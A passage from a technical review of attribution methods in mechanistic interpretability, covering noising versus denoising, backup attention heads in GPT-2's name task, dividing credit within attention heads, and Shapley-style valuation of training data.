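Now suppose C switches on if either A or B is on (an OR gate). Corrupting only one of them in the clean run changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep C on, so noising misses both. Restoring either one in the corrupted run switches C on, so denoising finds both.

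| Gate | Interaction | Noising effect of each input | Denoising effect of each input | Shapley credit of each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | +1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| OR | −1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The Shapley value credits both inputs, but it gives AND and OR gates identical scores. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) run both noising and denoising and compare the results. They label connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER, where the inputs add up. In GPT-2's name task, deleting two connections into an AND gate did about as much damage as deleting one, while deleting one connection into an OR gate did little damage. The labels are only reliable if the two searches return circuits of about the same size, because otherwise some ADDER connections are mislabeled.

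Many automated searches are greedy, meaning they test components one at a time and discard each one that seems unnecessary before testing the next. At an OR gate, a greedy noising search discards A because B alone is enough to produce the output, and then keeps B because it has become necessary. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. Chen and colleagues show that a greedy denoising search does the same at an AND gate. The order of testing therefore determines which of two identical components gets the credit.

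### The same heads ranked both ways

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The table lists six of the heads. The last column is the average of the two effects, which is the Shapley credit when the only two causes are the head and the rest of the model.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction | Average |
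|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 | 1.43 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 | 0.31 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.82 (3) | 0.38 (10) | −0.44 | 0.60 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 | 0.30 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | +1.24 | 0.60 |
| 5.5 | Detects the repeated name | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | +1.06 | 0.55 |

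Head 9.6 is second in one ranking and third from last in the noising ranking. Someone with only the noising result would think the head slightly hurts the model.

Denoising favours heads near the end of a chain. When a researcher restores head 9.9 in a corrupted run, its clean output already reflects the earlier heads that determined which name it copies, so it gets credit for their work too. Restoring head 8.6 alone has almost no effect, because the corrupted sentence has no repeated name for the later heads to avoid. Noising favours heads that the clean run needs, and the S-inhibition heads are harder to replace than the name movers.

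Three of the four backups that resemble name movers still score low under noising when all three name movers are removed. Their effects change by no more than 0.02, so their low scores can't be explained by the name movers already doing the job. Other heads change more. The effect of head 10.2, one of the less typical backups, grows from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of the negative name mover 10.7 goes from −1.25 to +0.27. Much of what looks like compensation by backups may therefore be an opposing head that no longer opposes, similar to what McGrath and colleagues saw in their late layers.

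### Holding the backups fixed

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., October 2026) applies a solution from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her leave-one-out effect is zero. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so she gets the credit.

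In a language model, the researcher first runs the clean prompt and saves every head's output. They choose a set M of heads to corrupt and a set W of later heads, called witnesses, to pin at their saved outputs. Then they corrupt M, let everything outside W recompute, and measure how far the score falls:

effect of M with W pinned = Y(M clean, W clean) − Y(M corrupted, W clean)

Y is the logit difference on the clean prompt. Nobody knows in advance which heads are backups, so the method averages this effect over many random choices of M and W. The paper calls this average a witness-integrated effect.

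With ordinary noising, the backups outrank the name movers, 0.74 to 0.14. With witnesses, the name movers lead by 1.16 to 0.60.

Both cases are leave-one-out tests that corrupt M and measure the loss, so the ranking reversed mainly because the value function changed. The cases differ in how they keep the other causes in place. In ordinary noising, the other heads stay in the network but respond to the corruption of M. Heads used as witnesses are held at exactly the output they had before M was corrupted.

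Pinning assumes that a head should be judged against this earlier output. That is reasonable for measuring what the head contributed on a particular run, but less so for predicting what would happen without the head, because once a name mover is gone, its backups no longer behave as if it were there.

Pinning a head also blocks the effects that other heads normally have through it. The S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so pinning the name movers removes most of the S-inhibition heads' effect. Averaging over many witness sets reduces this problem, but the average then mixes runs in which a head could act normally with runs in which it couldn't.

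The reversal is also weaker evidence than it looks. If every later head is held fixed, a head can only affect the output directly or through the components between the attention layers. Wang and colleagues measured those same paths in 2022 to find the name movers, so we should expect a score that nearly repeats their measurement to rank the name movers first.

### Measuring what grows after removal

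Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, published in July, let the backups respond and measure the response. The analyst supplies a set of primary heads S, and the method scores every other head u:

growth of u = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S in place

Here u's effect is the change in the model's predictions when u is ablated. An irrelevant head has little effect whether or not the primary heads are ablated, while a backup has little effect until they are. Gong and colleagues prove that no score calculated for one component at a time in the intact model can always distinguish the two, because a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to a head that does nothing.

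If S is treated as a single cause, the change in u's effect is the interaction between u and S with its sign reversed. The method therefore measures the interaction without dividing it between them, an option a later section considers. Because the method compares the sizes of effects and ignores their signs, a head that switched from hurting the model to helping it by the same amount would score zero. At least one labelled backup, head 11.2, does switch from hurting to helping when the name movers are removed.

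When the researchers removed the three name movers, the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, a drop of 11%. They then ranked the remaining 141 heads and measured how high the eight labelled backups placed, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, and 0.5 is chance.

| Score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
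| Best score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Best score from the model without name movers | 0.767 |
| Growth between the two | 0.941 |

The labels favour this method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by knocking out the same three name movers. A score modelled more closely on their procedure did even better, at 0.971. But two further checks don't depend on that overlap in the same way.

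In the first, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers. Using the 16 closest matches as the primary set gave an average area of only 0.40, so a general disturbance isn't enough to expose the backups.

In the second, they removed the name movers and froze other heads at their original outputs, which stops those heads from compensating. Freezing the eight heads with the highest growth reduced the logit difference by another 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight labelled backups and 0.27, with a wide margin of error, for eight random heads. The method had apparently found heads that do more of the repair than those in the 2022 list, so it is probably better to treat that list as provisional.

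They also tested whether the new heads complete the circuit by comparing how the circuit and the full model responded to losing the name movers. Adding the top eight heads cut the gap between the two responses from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented 2022 circuit. But choosing the heads with the largest effects after removal reduced the gap to 0.18, so a small gap doesn't prove that a method has found the right heads.

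Evidence from other settings is weaker. Growth agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other language models, the chosen heads completed a different circuit better than random heads did. They beat a more demanding control, the model's next-strongest heads of the same type, in five.

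### Keeping a circuit and removing it

A faithfulness test corrupts everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour survives, while a removal test corrupts only the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. Chen and colleagues show why the same circuit often won't do best on both tests.

In a model whose output is (A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄), the smallest faithful circuit needs both inputs to the AND gate but only one input to the OR gate, for example A₁, A₂ and A₃. Removing those three would leave A₄, which is enough to keep the OR gate on. The smallest circuit whose removal turns off both gates contains one input to the AND gate and both inputs to the OR gate, for example A₁, A₃ and A₄. Keeping only those three would leave the AND gate off, because it also needs A₂.

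Backup heads are like the spare inputs to an OR gate, so a faithfulness test gives little reason to include them. For example, Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that their 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's score, while a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the negative name movers came within 0.1.

Removing more heads sometimes does less damage. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. No single number describes how much the 118 heads outside the circuit matter, because they add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is working and subtract 1.08 when it isn't.

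Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues designed JuntaLearner, a method for finding circuits, with removal in mind. It gives every head an adjustable weight, draws sets of heads according to those weights, and corrupts each set. It then raises the weights of heads in the sets whose corruption does the most damage. The sets shrink over time, from 20 heads to 1 in GPT-2, so that the method can detect heads that matter only as a group before it separates them.

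They compared the resulting rankings with others on five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The scores below are averages over all fifteen task-model pairs, with a maximum of 1 and extra weight given to small circuits. The last column shows the damage to the target task minus the average damage to other tasks.

| Ranking | Removal | Faithfulness | Removal minus side effects |
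|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

Edge attribution patching is a fast approximation to noising that uses gradients. Matryoshka Attribution is a trained method, like JuntaLearner, but it learns by corrupting everything outside the circuit. Each of these two trained methods did best on the test that most resembles its training. Matryoshka Attribution beat the one-setting version of JuntaLearner on faithfulness in eight of the fifteen combinations, while JuntaLearner did better on removal in twelve.

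More surprisingly, plain noising, the leave-one-out test that the paper sets out to improve on, nearly ties with the one-setting version on average. The tuned version's lead is larger, but the researchers picked its settings using the same scores that they report. The new method's clearest advantage is speed on the largest model, where training took 14 to 16 minutes and testing every head separately took 97.

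Pinning witnesses contributed little to these results. It had put the name movers back on top in GPT-2, but it did not produce a better list of heads to remove. Pinning all the eligible later heads lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3 it reduced side effects but made the other two scores worse. The default setting for GPT-2 pins nothing. Pinning probably didn't help because the removal test lets backups respond, and a ranking trained with the backups frozen is not trained to include them.

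### How much circuits vary

Part of the disagreement between circuits comes from ordinary variation in the data. For 22 of the 26 heads in the name circuit, the variation in the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the average effect. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced this variation through the whole search process. They resampled the prompts 100 times, paraphrased them, and changed the corruption and the method of averaging. Even the exact effects of single connections varied widely between inputs. Fast approximations added noise, and the final step, choosing which connections to keep, turned small differences in scores into large differences between circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers always resample and report how stable their circuits are.

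The choice of corrupted prompt also matters, because it is the baseline. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.51 between the noising and denoising effects in GPT-2 small when they replaced the names with random ones. When they only swapped the two names, it was 0.92. A swap changes little in the network, so interactions have little effect and the two rules nearly agree. But the swapped sentence still contains a repeated name, so the experiment misses heads that detect repetition. Head 5.5 ranks second under noising with random names but isn't in the top 26 with swapped names. The two directions can therefore agree simply because the experiment changed too little to reveal the interactions.

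*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more reassuring interpretation of the instability. The researchers extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using either rare or common words. The circuits had different connections but worked about equally well on each other's words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers trained small models to use different components for two different rules, the same tests detected the difference. Differences between circuits for the copying task therefore probably don't indicate different mechanisms.

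Redundancy would produce this pattern. A greedy search has to pick one input to each OR gate, and a slight change in the data can change which one it picks. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This makes sense for describing how a model normally works, but it could backfire for removal, because an engineer would need to find the backups that appear in only some of the runs. Pooling the connections from all the runs would be a safer starting point.

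### Which heads to monitor or remove

Suppose a similar circuit supplied part of a harmful answer instead of the name "Mary", and a safety team had to decide what to do about it.

If the team ranked heads by denoising, it would choose the three name movers. These heads are a sensible place for a monitor because they write the answer to the output during normal operation, but they are a poor choice for removal because the model keeps about 90% or more of its score without them. Monitoring and removing them would be worse than doing either alone, because the monitor would detect nothing while the behaviour continued.

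A team that ranked heads by noising would start with heads 8.6 and 5.5. Corrupting head 8.6 alone lowers the logit difference by 1.21, so this list is better for choosing which heads to remove. But these heads mainly help the model work out which name to avoid, so the team would learn less about what the model is about to write by monitoring them. A team using this list would also be less likely to monitor head 9.6, which does much of the writing.

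Heads far from the output may also contribute to other behaviours. On Qwen3, one gradient-based ranking matched the best methods on removal in four of five tasks. But in three tasks, removing the heads it ranked highest damaged the other tasks more than the target task, which the removal score does not measure.

The witness-integrated ranking would again identify the name movers, which again suits monitoring. To disable the behaviour, the team could instead use conditional co-ablation, which means removing the name movers, finding the heads whose effects grow, and adding those to the list. It would then need to repeat the procedure, since removing the first backups could expose others. Because ranking heads only produces candidates, the team would still have to remove the whole group at once, leave every other component free to respond, and measure both the target behaviour and the model's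 other abilities.

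## Dividing credit inside an attention head

The methods in the previous section treat each head as a single cause. But a head that copies "Mary" to the output both picks out the position that holds the name and carries information from there. Earlier components can influence either step, so a researcher who wants to trace the behaviour further back has to divide the head's credit between the two steps.

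Each head turns the residual stream into three lists of numbers. The query encodes what is relevant to the current position, the keys encode what each available position offers, and the values hold the information the head can move. The head combines them in three steps:

score of position j = query × key of j

weight of position j = e^(score of j) / sum of e^(score) over all positions

output = sum over positions of weight × value

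For lists of numbers, the first step multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Most models also divide the scores by a constant. The first and last steps are products, and the softmax between them makes the weights sum to one, so raising one position's score lowers the other positions' weights. This arithmetic doesn't determine how much credit each factor gets for a product.

### One head, six divisions

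Suppose an attention head attends to two positions, and every query, key and value is a single number. The first position has a value of 10 and a score of 2.197 (the natural logarithm of 9), which gives it a weight of 0.9. The second has a score of 0 and a value of 0, so the output is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The baseline is zero for the query and for the first position's key and value. If either the query or the key is zero, both scores are zero, the weights are equal and the output is 5. If the value is zero, the output is zero whatever the weights are. The value's separate effect is therefore 5, and the three-way interaction is 4, the head's gain from attending more to the first position than to the second.

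| Treatment | Query | Key | Value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 4 | 9 | 17 |
| Frozen attention | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Equal split at each product | 0.49 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 5.49 |
| UNPACK | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Shapley | 1.33 | 1.33 | 6.33 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.21 | 1.21 | 6.59 | 9 |

The query's credit ranges from 0 to 4, depending on the treatment. Researchers have used each of these treatments, or something close to it, on real language models.

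### Frozen attention

The simplest method keeps the attention weights fixed at what they were on a particular prompt. The head then multiplies each value vector by a constant, so no interaction is left to divide and the value vectors get all the credit.

Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Tracing* in 2025, work this way. The method replaces the parts of a model that process each position separately with a more interpretable substitute, then graphs how the substitute's features influence each other and the output. Freezing attention makes those influences linear, so they add up. But the graphs leave out how the model computed its attention, as a follow-up in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, points out.

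Freezing attention would hide an important step in GPT-2's name task. The S-inhibition heads work by changing the name movers' queries, and anything that acts only through a query would get no credit. The analyst could see that information moved from "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model predicted "Mary" rather than "John".

Even the link between two features can be hard to interpret, because it may run through dozens of heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) changed the model instead of the rule for dividing credit. The researchers trained GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo further, with a penalty on attention between positions, until only 0.22% and 0.44% of the attention connections were active. The models predicted text almost as well as before, and some circuits had a hundredth as many connections.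 The retrained model is useful to someone who can deploy it, but its circuits may not be the ones the original used.

### Equal splits and the order of multiplication

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes credit backwards from the model's output, one layer at a time. At a sum, each term gets credit in proportion to what it added. Products need a different rule. An early version for transformers, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants. A later one, AttnLRP, gives half the credit to each factor.

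In the example, the first position's weight and value each get 4.5. The weight's share then has to pass back through the softmax:

credit of a score = score × (credit of its weight − weight × total credit of all weights)

This gives 2.197 × (4.5 − 0.9 × 4.5) = 0.99, which the query and the key share equally. The rule assigns the remaining 3.51 to no cause. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defends such losses on the grounds that a softmax produces positive weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output is like a built-in constant. That justifies 2.5 of the missing credit, because the position would have had a weight of 0.5 if every score were zero. The other 1.01 is an error that arises because the rule uses the slope of the softmax at the final score, where the curve has already begun to level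 off.

Equal splits also depend on how the multiplications are grouped. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 gets half the credit, 12, and the 2 and 3 get 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and 4 get 6 each. In both cases, the Shapley value of each number is 8 and its leave-one-out effect is 24.

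A test of this on trained models used two attention networks with the same weights and no softmax. The networks classified handwritten digits identically but multiplied the queries, keys and values in different orders. AttnLRP's credits for the pixels had a correlation of only 0.79 between the two networks, while integrated gradients and leave-one-out each gave the same credits for both. An ordinary transformer can't reorder the products because the softmax comes between them, but AttnLRP still gives the value half the credit only because it enters last.

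Whether freezing or splitting works better depends on the test and the model. You et al. compared the scores from both methods with the effect of masking one word at a time in BERT, so leave-one-out is the standard here, as in the tests of SHAP. On sentences from film reviews, the correlation with these effects was 0.52 for frozen attention and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On full-length reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

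Arras and colleagues used grammar as the standard instead. They took about 29,000 sentences in which a model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and checked how often the verb's subject was one of the two tokens given the most credit.

| Model | Frozen attention | Equal splits |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.69 | 0.88 |

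A larger model from each family gave the same ranking, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why GPT-2 differs. An analyst therefore can't choose a rule for one model based on its scores on another. It would be safer to test both rules on the model being studied, using cases where the right answer is known.

### Query, key and value as three players

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, avoid the problem of ordering by dividing credit among the query, key and value all at once. They run a model on a clean and a corrupted prompt, then recompute a head's output for all eight combinations of clean and corrupted parts. They score each output by how far it points towards the right answer and away from the wrong one. If S(QK) is the score with a clean query and key and a corrupted value, the query's Shapley credit is

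⅓ [S(Q) − S(none)] + ⅙ [S(QK) − S(K)] + ⅙ [S(QV) − S(V)] + ⅓ [S(QKV) − S(KV)]

In the example, the first three brackets are zero and the last is 9 − 5 = 4, so the query gets 1.33. The key also gets 1.33. The value gets its separate effect of 5 plus a third of the interaction, which totals 6.33.

In GPT-2's name task, most of the name movers' credit went to the query and most of the S-inhibition heads' credit went to the key. The result for the name movers matches that of Wang and colleagues, who found by patching that the information about which name to avoid reaches those heads through their queries. The result for the S-inhibition heads is harder to reconcile with their work, because they found that the heads that detect the repeated name act on the S-inhibition heads through the values.

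Both results could be true. Patching one connection measures what particular earlier heads send, while the Shapley division covers every difference between the clean and corrupted prompts, whatever its source. Saurez and colleagues also look only at the last position in the sentence. I would not be surprised if a different corrupted prompt moved the S-inhibition heads' credit from the key to the value.

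### Integrated gradients through the softmax

In the example, integrated gradients assign 1.21 to the query, 1.21 to the key and 6.59 to the value, close to the Shapley credits. Unlike AttnLRP's softmax rule, the method adds up gradients along the whole curve, so it loses no credit.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses integrated gradients more narrowly, to explain why a head attends to a particular position. Its method, ACC++, breaks the query and the keys into signals. Each signal is one earlier component's output along one direction that the head responds to. ACC++ scores every signal by its contribution to the attention weight, then removes the highest-scoring signals one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. It keeps the removed signals as the explanation.

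An earlier version of the method scored signals by their effect on the raw score, before the softmax, so it gave credit to signals that don't change the attention weights. For example, if a signal raises the scores of two positions from 2 and 0 to 3 and 1, the weights stay the same. Scoring signals by their effect on the weight itself excludes them.

The new circuits have far fewer connections. On the name task, the average fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. But Franco and colleagues also defined the signals more precisely in the new version, so the softmax accounts for only part of the reduction.

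ACC++ assigns credit for the attention weight. The value plays no part in that weight, so it gets no credit. The analyst learns why the head attended to "Mary" but not what it copied from there. Frozen attention has the opposite limitation, so explaining a whole behaviour would require both kinds of analysis.

### Competition between positions

The softmax can also make an influential position appear to have no effect. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If an experimenter removes the first position's score, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both moves all the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0.

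The two positions form an OR gate, like a name mover and its backup, but within a single head. Leave-one-out therefore gives neither position any credit, and the Shapley value gives each ½.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair and prove that gradients miss it too. If g is the slope of the model's output with respect to a position's weight, then

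slope for score j = weight of j × sum over other positions k of [weight of k × (g of j − g of k)]

Positions with the same content have the same g, so the difference between them is zero. Only a position with different content could add to the sum, and the only one here has a weight of zero. The slope is therefore zero for both scores, although the slope for each weight is 1.

The result therefore depends on where the experimenter intervenes. If they set a weight to zero after the softmax, the other weights stay the same and the output falls by 0.5. The two effects then add up to 1, and the redundancy disappears. Two researchers reporting "removing attention to position 1" could get 0 and 0.5 from the same head because they defined different value functions.

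Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair among the most important 1% of attention weights in several language models. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal slopes. They found cases in every input, with averages between 65 and 1,200 depending on the model and the data. In the examples they plotted, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

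### Changing the gradients

Their remedy, gradient interaction modifications, or GIM, leaves the model's output alone and makes three changes to the backward calculation of gradients.

The first change addresses self-repair by recomputing the softmax at a temperature of 2, which flattens the weights. If the three weights in the example were 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the slope for the first score would be 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.01. After flattening, the weights are about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the product rises to about 0.04. The third position now has more weight, so the slope reflects what would happen if both of the others lost weight.

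The second concerns normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before it enters each component. Removing one component's output shrinks the total, so the rescaling amplifies the others and hides some of the effect of the removal. GIM treats the scaling factor as a constant.

The third corrects double counting in products. Suppose an input of 3 produces a query of 3 × 4 = 12 and a key of 3 × 5 = 15, for a score of 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the score by 180. But the gradient estimate is 3 × (4 × 15 + 5 × 12) = 360, because it counts the full 180 through the query and again through the key. GIM halves the gradient at each product, as AttnLRP does. For two factors and a baseline of zero, this is the Shapley split.

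Edin and colleagues compared GIM with other methods on a public benchmark for finding circuits, using GPT-2, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks included the name task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. GIM averaged 2.13 on a score for how well circuits of various sizes perform the task, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier gradient method with a full set of results and 0.93 for ordinary edge attribution patching.

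A score above 1 means that the circuits tend to outperform the full model, which can happen when they leave out components that push against the right answer. The benchmark's other score measures how closely circuits match the full model's behaviour, and GIM did only about as well on it as the earlier method. GIM therefore seems better at finding components that promote an answer than at reproducing what the model does. Edin and colleagues suggest that it distinguishes helpful components from harmful ones more accurately.

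They also used GIM to score input words in seven models on six datasets. GIM did best in most cases, and AttnLRP was usually close. They then removed each of the three changes in turn in five of the models. One measure was how much a prediction weakens when the highest-scoring words are deleted. Without the halving, this measure fell in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 0.30. Without the softmax change, it fell in 17 and rose in 9, and the average drop was less than 0.01.

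So a simple rule for dividing products contributed a great deal on this measure, and the paper's new idea, the correction for self-repair, added little. The correction might matter more for finding circuits, but the paper ran this comparison only on input words because that took less compute.

Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax change assumes a disturbance always affects all the competing scores. When it affects only one, the small leave-one-out effect is correct. The halving is also crude because it assumes that a component acts equally through the query and the key.

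### Credit without causal effect

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) introduces UNPACK, a method that combines frozen attention with an equal split. UNPACK holds the attention weights fixed to divide a head's credit among positions. It then gives a third of each position's credit to each of the query, key and value, and divides each third among the earlier components that produced that query, key or value. Unlike ordinary frozen attention, UNPACK records the route by which each component contributed.

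The routes agree well with the 2022 findings on GPT-2's name task. In 100 prompts, the S-inhibition heads always appeared among the sources of the name movers' queries, with a median rank of 1. They appeared among the sources of the keys only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10.

The division into thirds is a choice. In the example with an output of 9, the query and key together get 6, although removing both lowers the output by only 4. Chen, Plaat and van Stein report that their results are stable under other settings. They also found that UNPACK's scores for how strongly one component affects another predict the damage from cutting that connection, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers. But those scores come from an earlier step that doesn't use the thirds, so the correlations aren't evidence for dividing credit that way.

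The treatments also disagree about how strongly the model suppresses the repeated name. Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared the credit the second "John" gets for predicting "John" with the credit a non-repeated name gets in the same place. After they adjusted for position, suppression cancelled 67% of the usual credit under frozen attention, 89% under AttnLRP and 109% under UNPACK. Frozen attention probably shows the least suppression because much of it works through queries. Chen and colleagues make clear that there is no correct percentage to compare these with.

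Most importantly, components in the first layer, layer 0, got high credit on every prompt, including control prompts with three different names, where there is no repeated name to detect. In contrast, the heads that patching had identified in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the main sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts.

The first-layer components therefore seem to act like a constant that the model adds for every sentence. Their credit correctly measures what they add to the sum, but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "Mary". An engineer who removed them because of their high credit could make the model worse on every other sentence too.

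Comparing credits on matched prompts exposes this problem, but such prompts are not always available. Chen, Plaat and van Stein had no suitable ones for another GPT-2 task, in which the model completes a range of years with a later year, so they could not separate constant contributions from those specific to the task.

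## Valuing and tracing training data

The heads and features in the last three sections developed during training, so a safety team can also ask which training examples led to a behaviour. Training-data attribution scores each example, or each source of examples, by how much it contributed. Developers use the scores to find harmful data, to choose what to train on when they can't use everything, and to decide how much to pay the people who supplied the data.

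Each entry in the value function now comes from training a model on a subset of the data and measuring its performance. For 1,000 examples the function has about 10³⁰¹ entries, so researchers sample subsets or use approximations. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) proposed using the Shapley value to value training data, a method they called Data Shapley. They stress that an example's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the data.

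### A family of weighted averages

Most rules for training data follow one recipe. Take an example and every group of s other examples, measure how much the outcome changes when the example joins each group, and average those changes. Then repeat this for every group size and combine the averages:

credit of an example = sum over s of (weight of size s × average change on joining s others)

A rule of this form is called a semivalue. Semivalues differ only in their weights, which for three examples are:

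| Rule | Joining no others | Joining one other | Joining two others |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-in | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Beta Shapley, settings 4 and 1 | 2/3 | 4/15 | 1/15 |
| Data Shapley | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Data Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Data Shapley divides weight equally among group sizes, while Data Banzhaf divides it equally among all groups, most of which are middle-sized. With 1,000 examples, more than 99% of Data Banzhaf's weight falls on groups of 450 to 550. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) introduced a version with two settings, which matches Data Shapley when both are 1. Raising the first setting moves weight towards small groups, and raising the second moves it towards leave-one-out.

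Kwon and Zou also explain that dropping efficiency from the Shapley axioms and keeping the other three gives the semivalues. This undercuts one of the original arguments for Data Shapley. Ghorbani and Zou reject leave-one-out because they say it violates three fairness conditions, but it satisfies all three (dummy, symmetry and additivity) and fails only efficiency. Kwon and Zou argue that efficiency isn't essential in machine learning, since doubling every credit changes the sum but not the ranking. That seems right if the goal is only to find the worst examples.

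### Two copies of one document

Suppose documents D and D′ are near-copies, and training on either or both raises some measured behaviour by 10. Document E adds 4 whatever else is in the data, so training on all three raises the behaviour by 14.

| Rule | D | D′ | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| First-in | 10 | 10 | 4 | 24 |
| Data Shapley | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Data Banzhaf | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
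| Beta Shapley, settings 4 and 1 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |

Leave-one-out makes E look like the only document that matters, because deleting either copy alone changes nothing. If the behaviour is harmful, a developer who deletes E removes only 4 of the 14. The Shapley value ranks the copies first, but deleting only D would have no effect, since D′ still supplies the 10. The developer has to delete both copies, and the values 5, 5 and 4 don't show that D and D′ are duplicates.

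With a third copy, Data Shapley splits the 10 three ways, so each copy gets 3.33 and E ranks first again. With 100 copies, each would get 0.1. Grouping the copies before scoring them gives the group the full 10, so the analyst faces the same choice of units as with words and tokens.

Copies also matter when the scores determine payments. If one seller owns D and another owns D′, Data Shapley gives them 5 each. The second seller could upload D′ twice, own two of the three copies and collect 6.67. Data Banzhaf gives 2.5 to each of three copies, so the second seller would gain nothing and still get 5, but the first seller's credit would fall from 5 to 2.5. Uploading D′ a third time would lower the second seller's total to 3.75.

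Some methods, such as TracIn, can give identical copies of a training example different scores. TracIn compares the gradients of a training example and a test example at successive steps of training, and adds up the results. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, count it as an advantage of TracIn that duplicates need not get identical scores, although the symmetry axiom requires them to. In a particular training run, a model may learn a fact from the first copy it sees and gain little from the second. The axiom applies to a table of outcomes for subsets, which doesn't record that order.

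### Noise in large groups, guesswork in small ones

Kwon and Zou prefer to give small groups more weight because one more example barely changes a model that has already trained on many. They took 200 examples, mislabelled 10% of them, and compared the average change from adding a correct example with that from adding a mislabelled one. The averages differed clearly in small groups but were indistinguishable in groups larger than about 150.

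*Data Banzhaf* (2022) considers noise in the measurements, such as the randomness that makes two training runs on the same data produce different models. It proves that, among all semivalues, the one that weights every subset equally has the largest safety margin against such noise. Data Shapley and leave-one-out do worse because they weight some subsets heavily, so an error in one of those subsets has a large effect.

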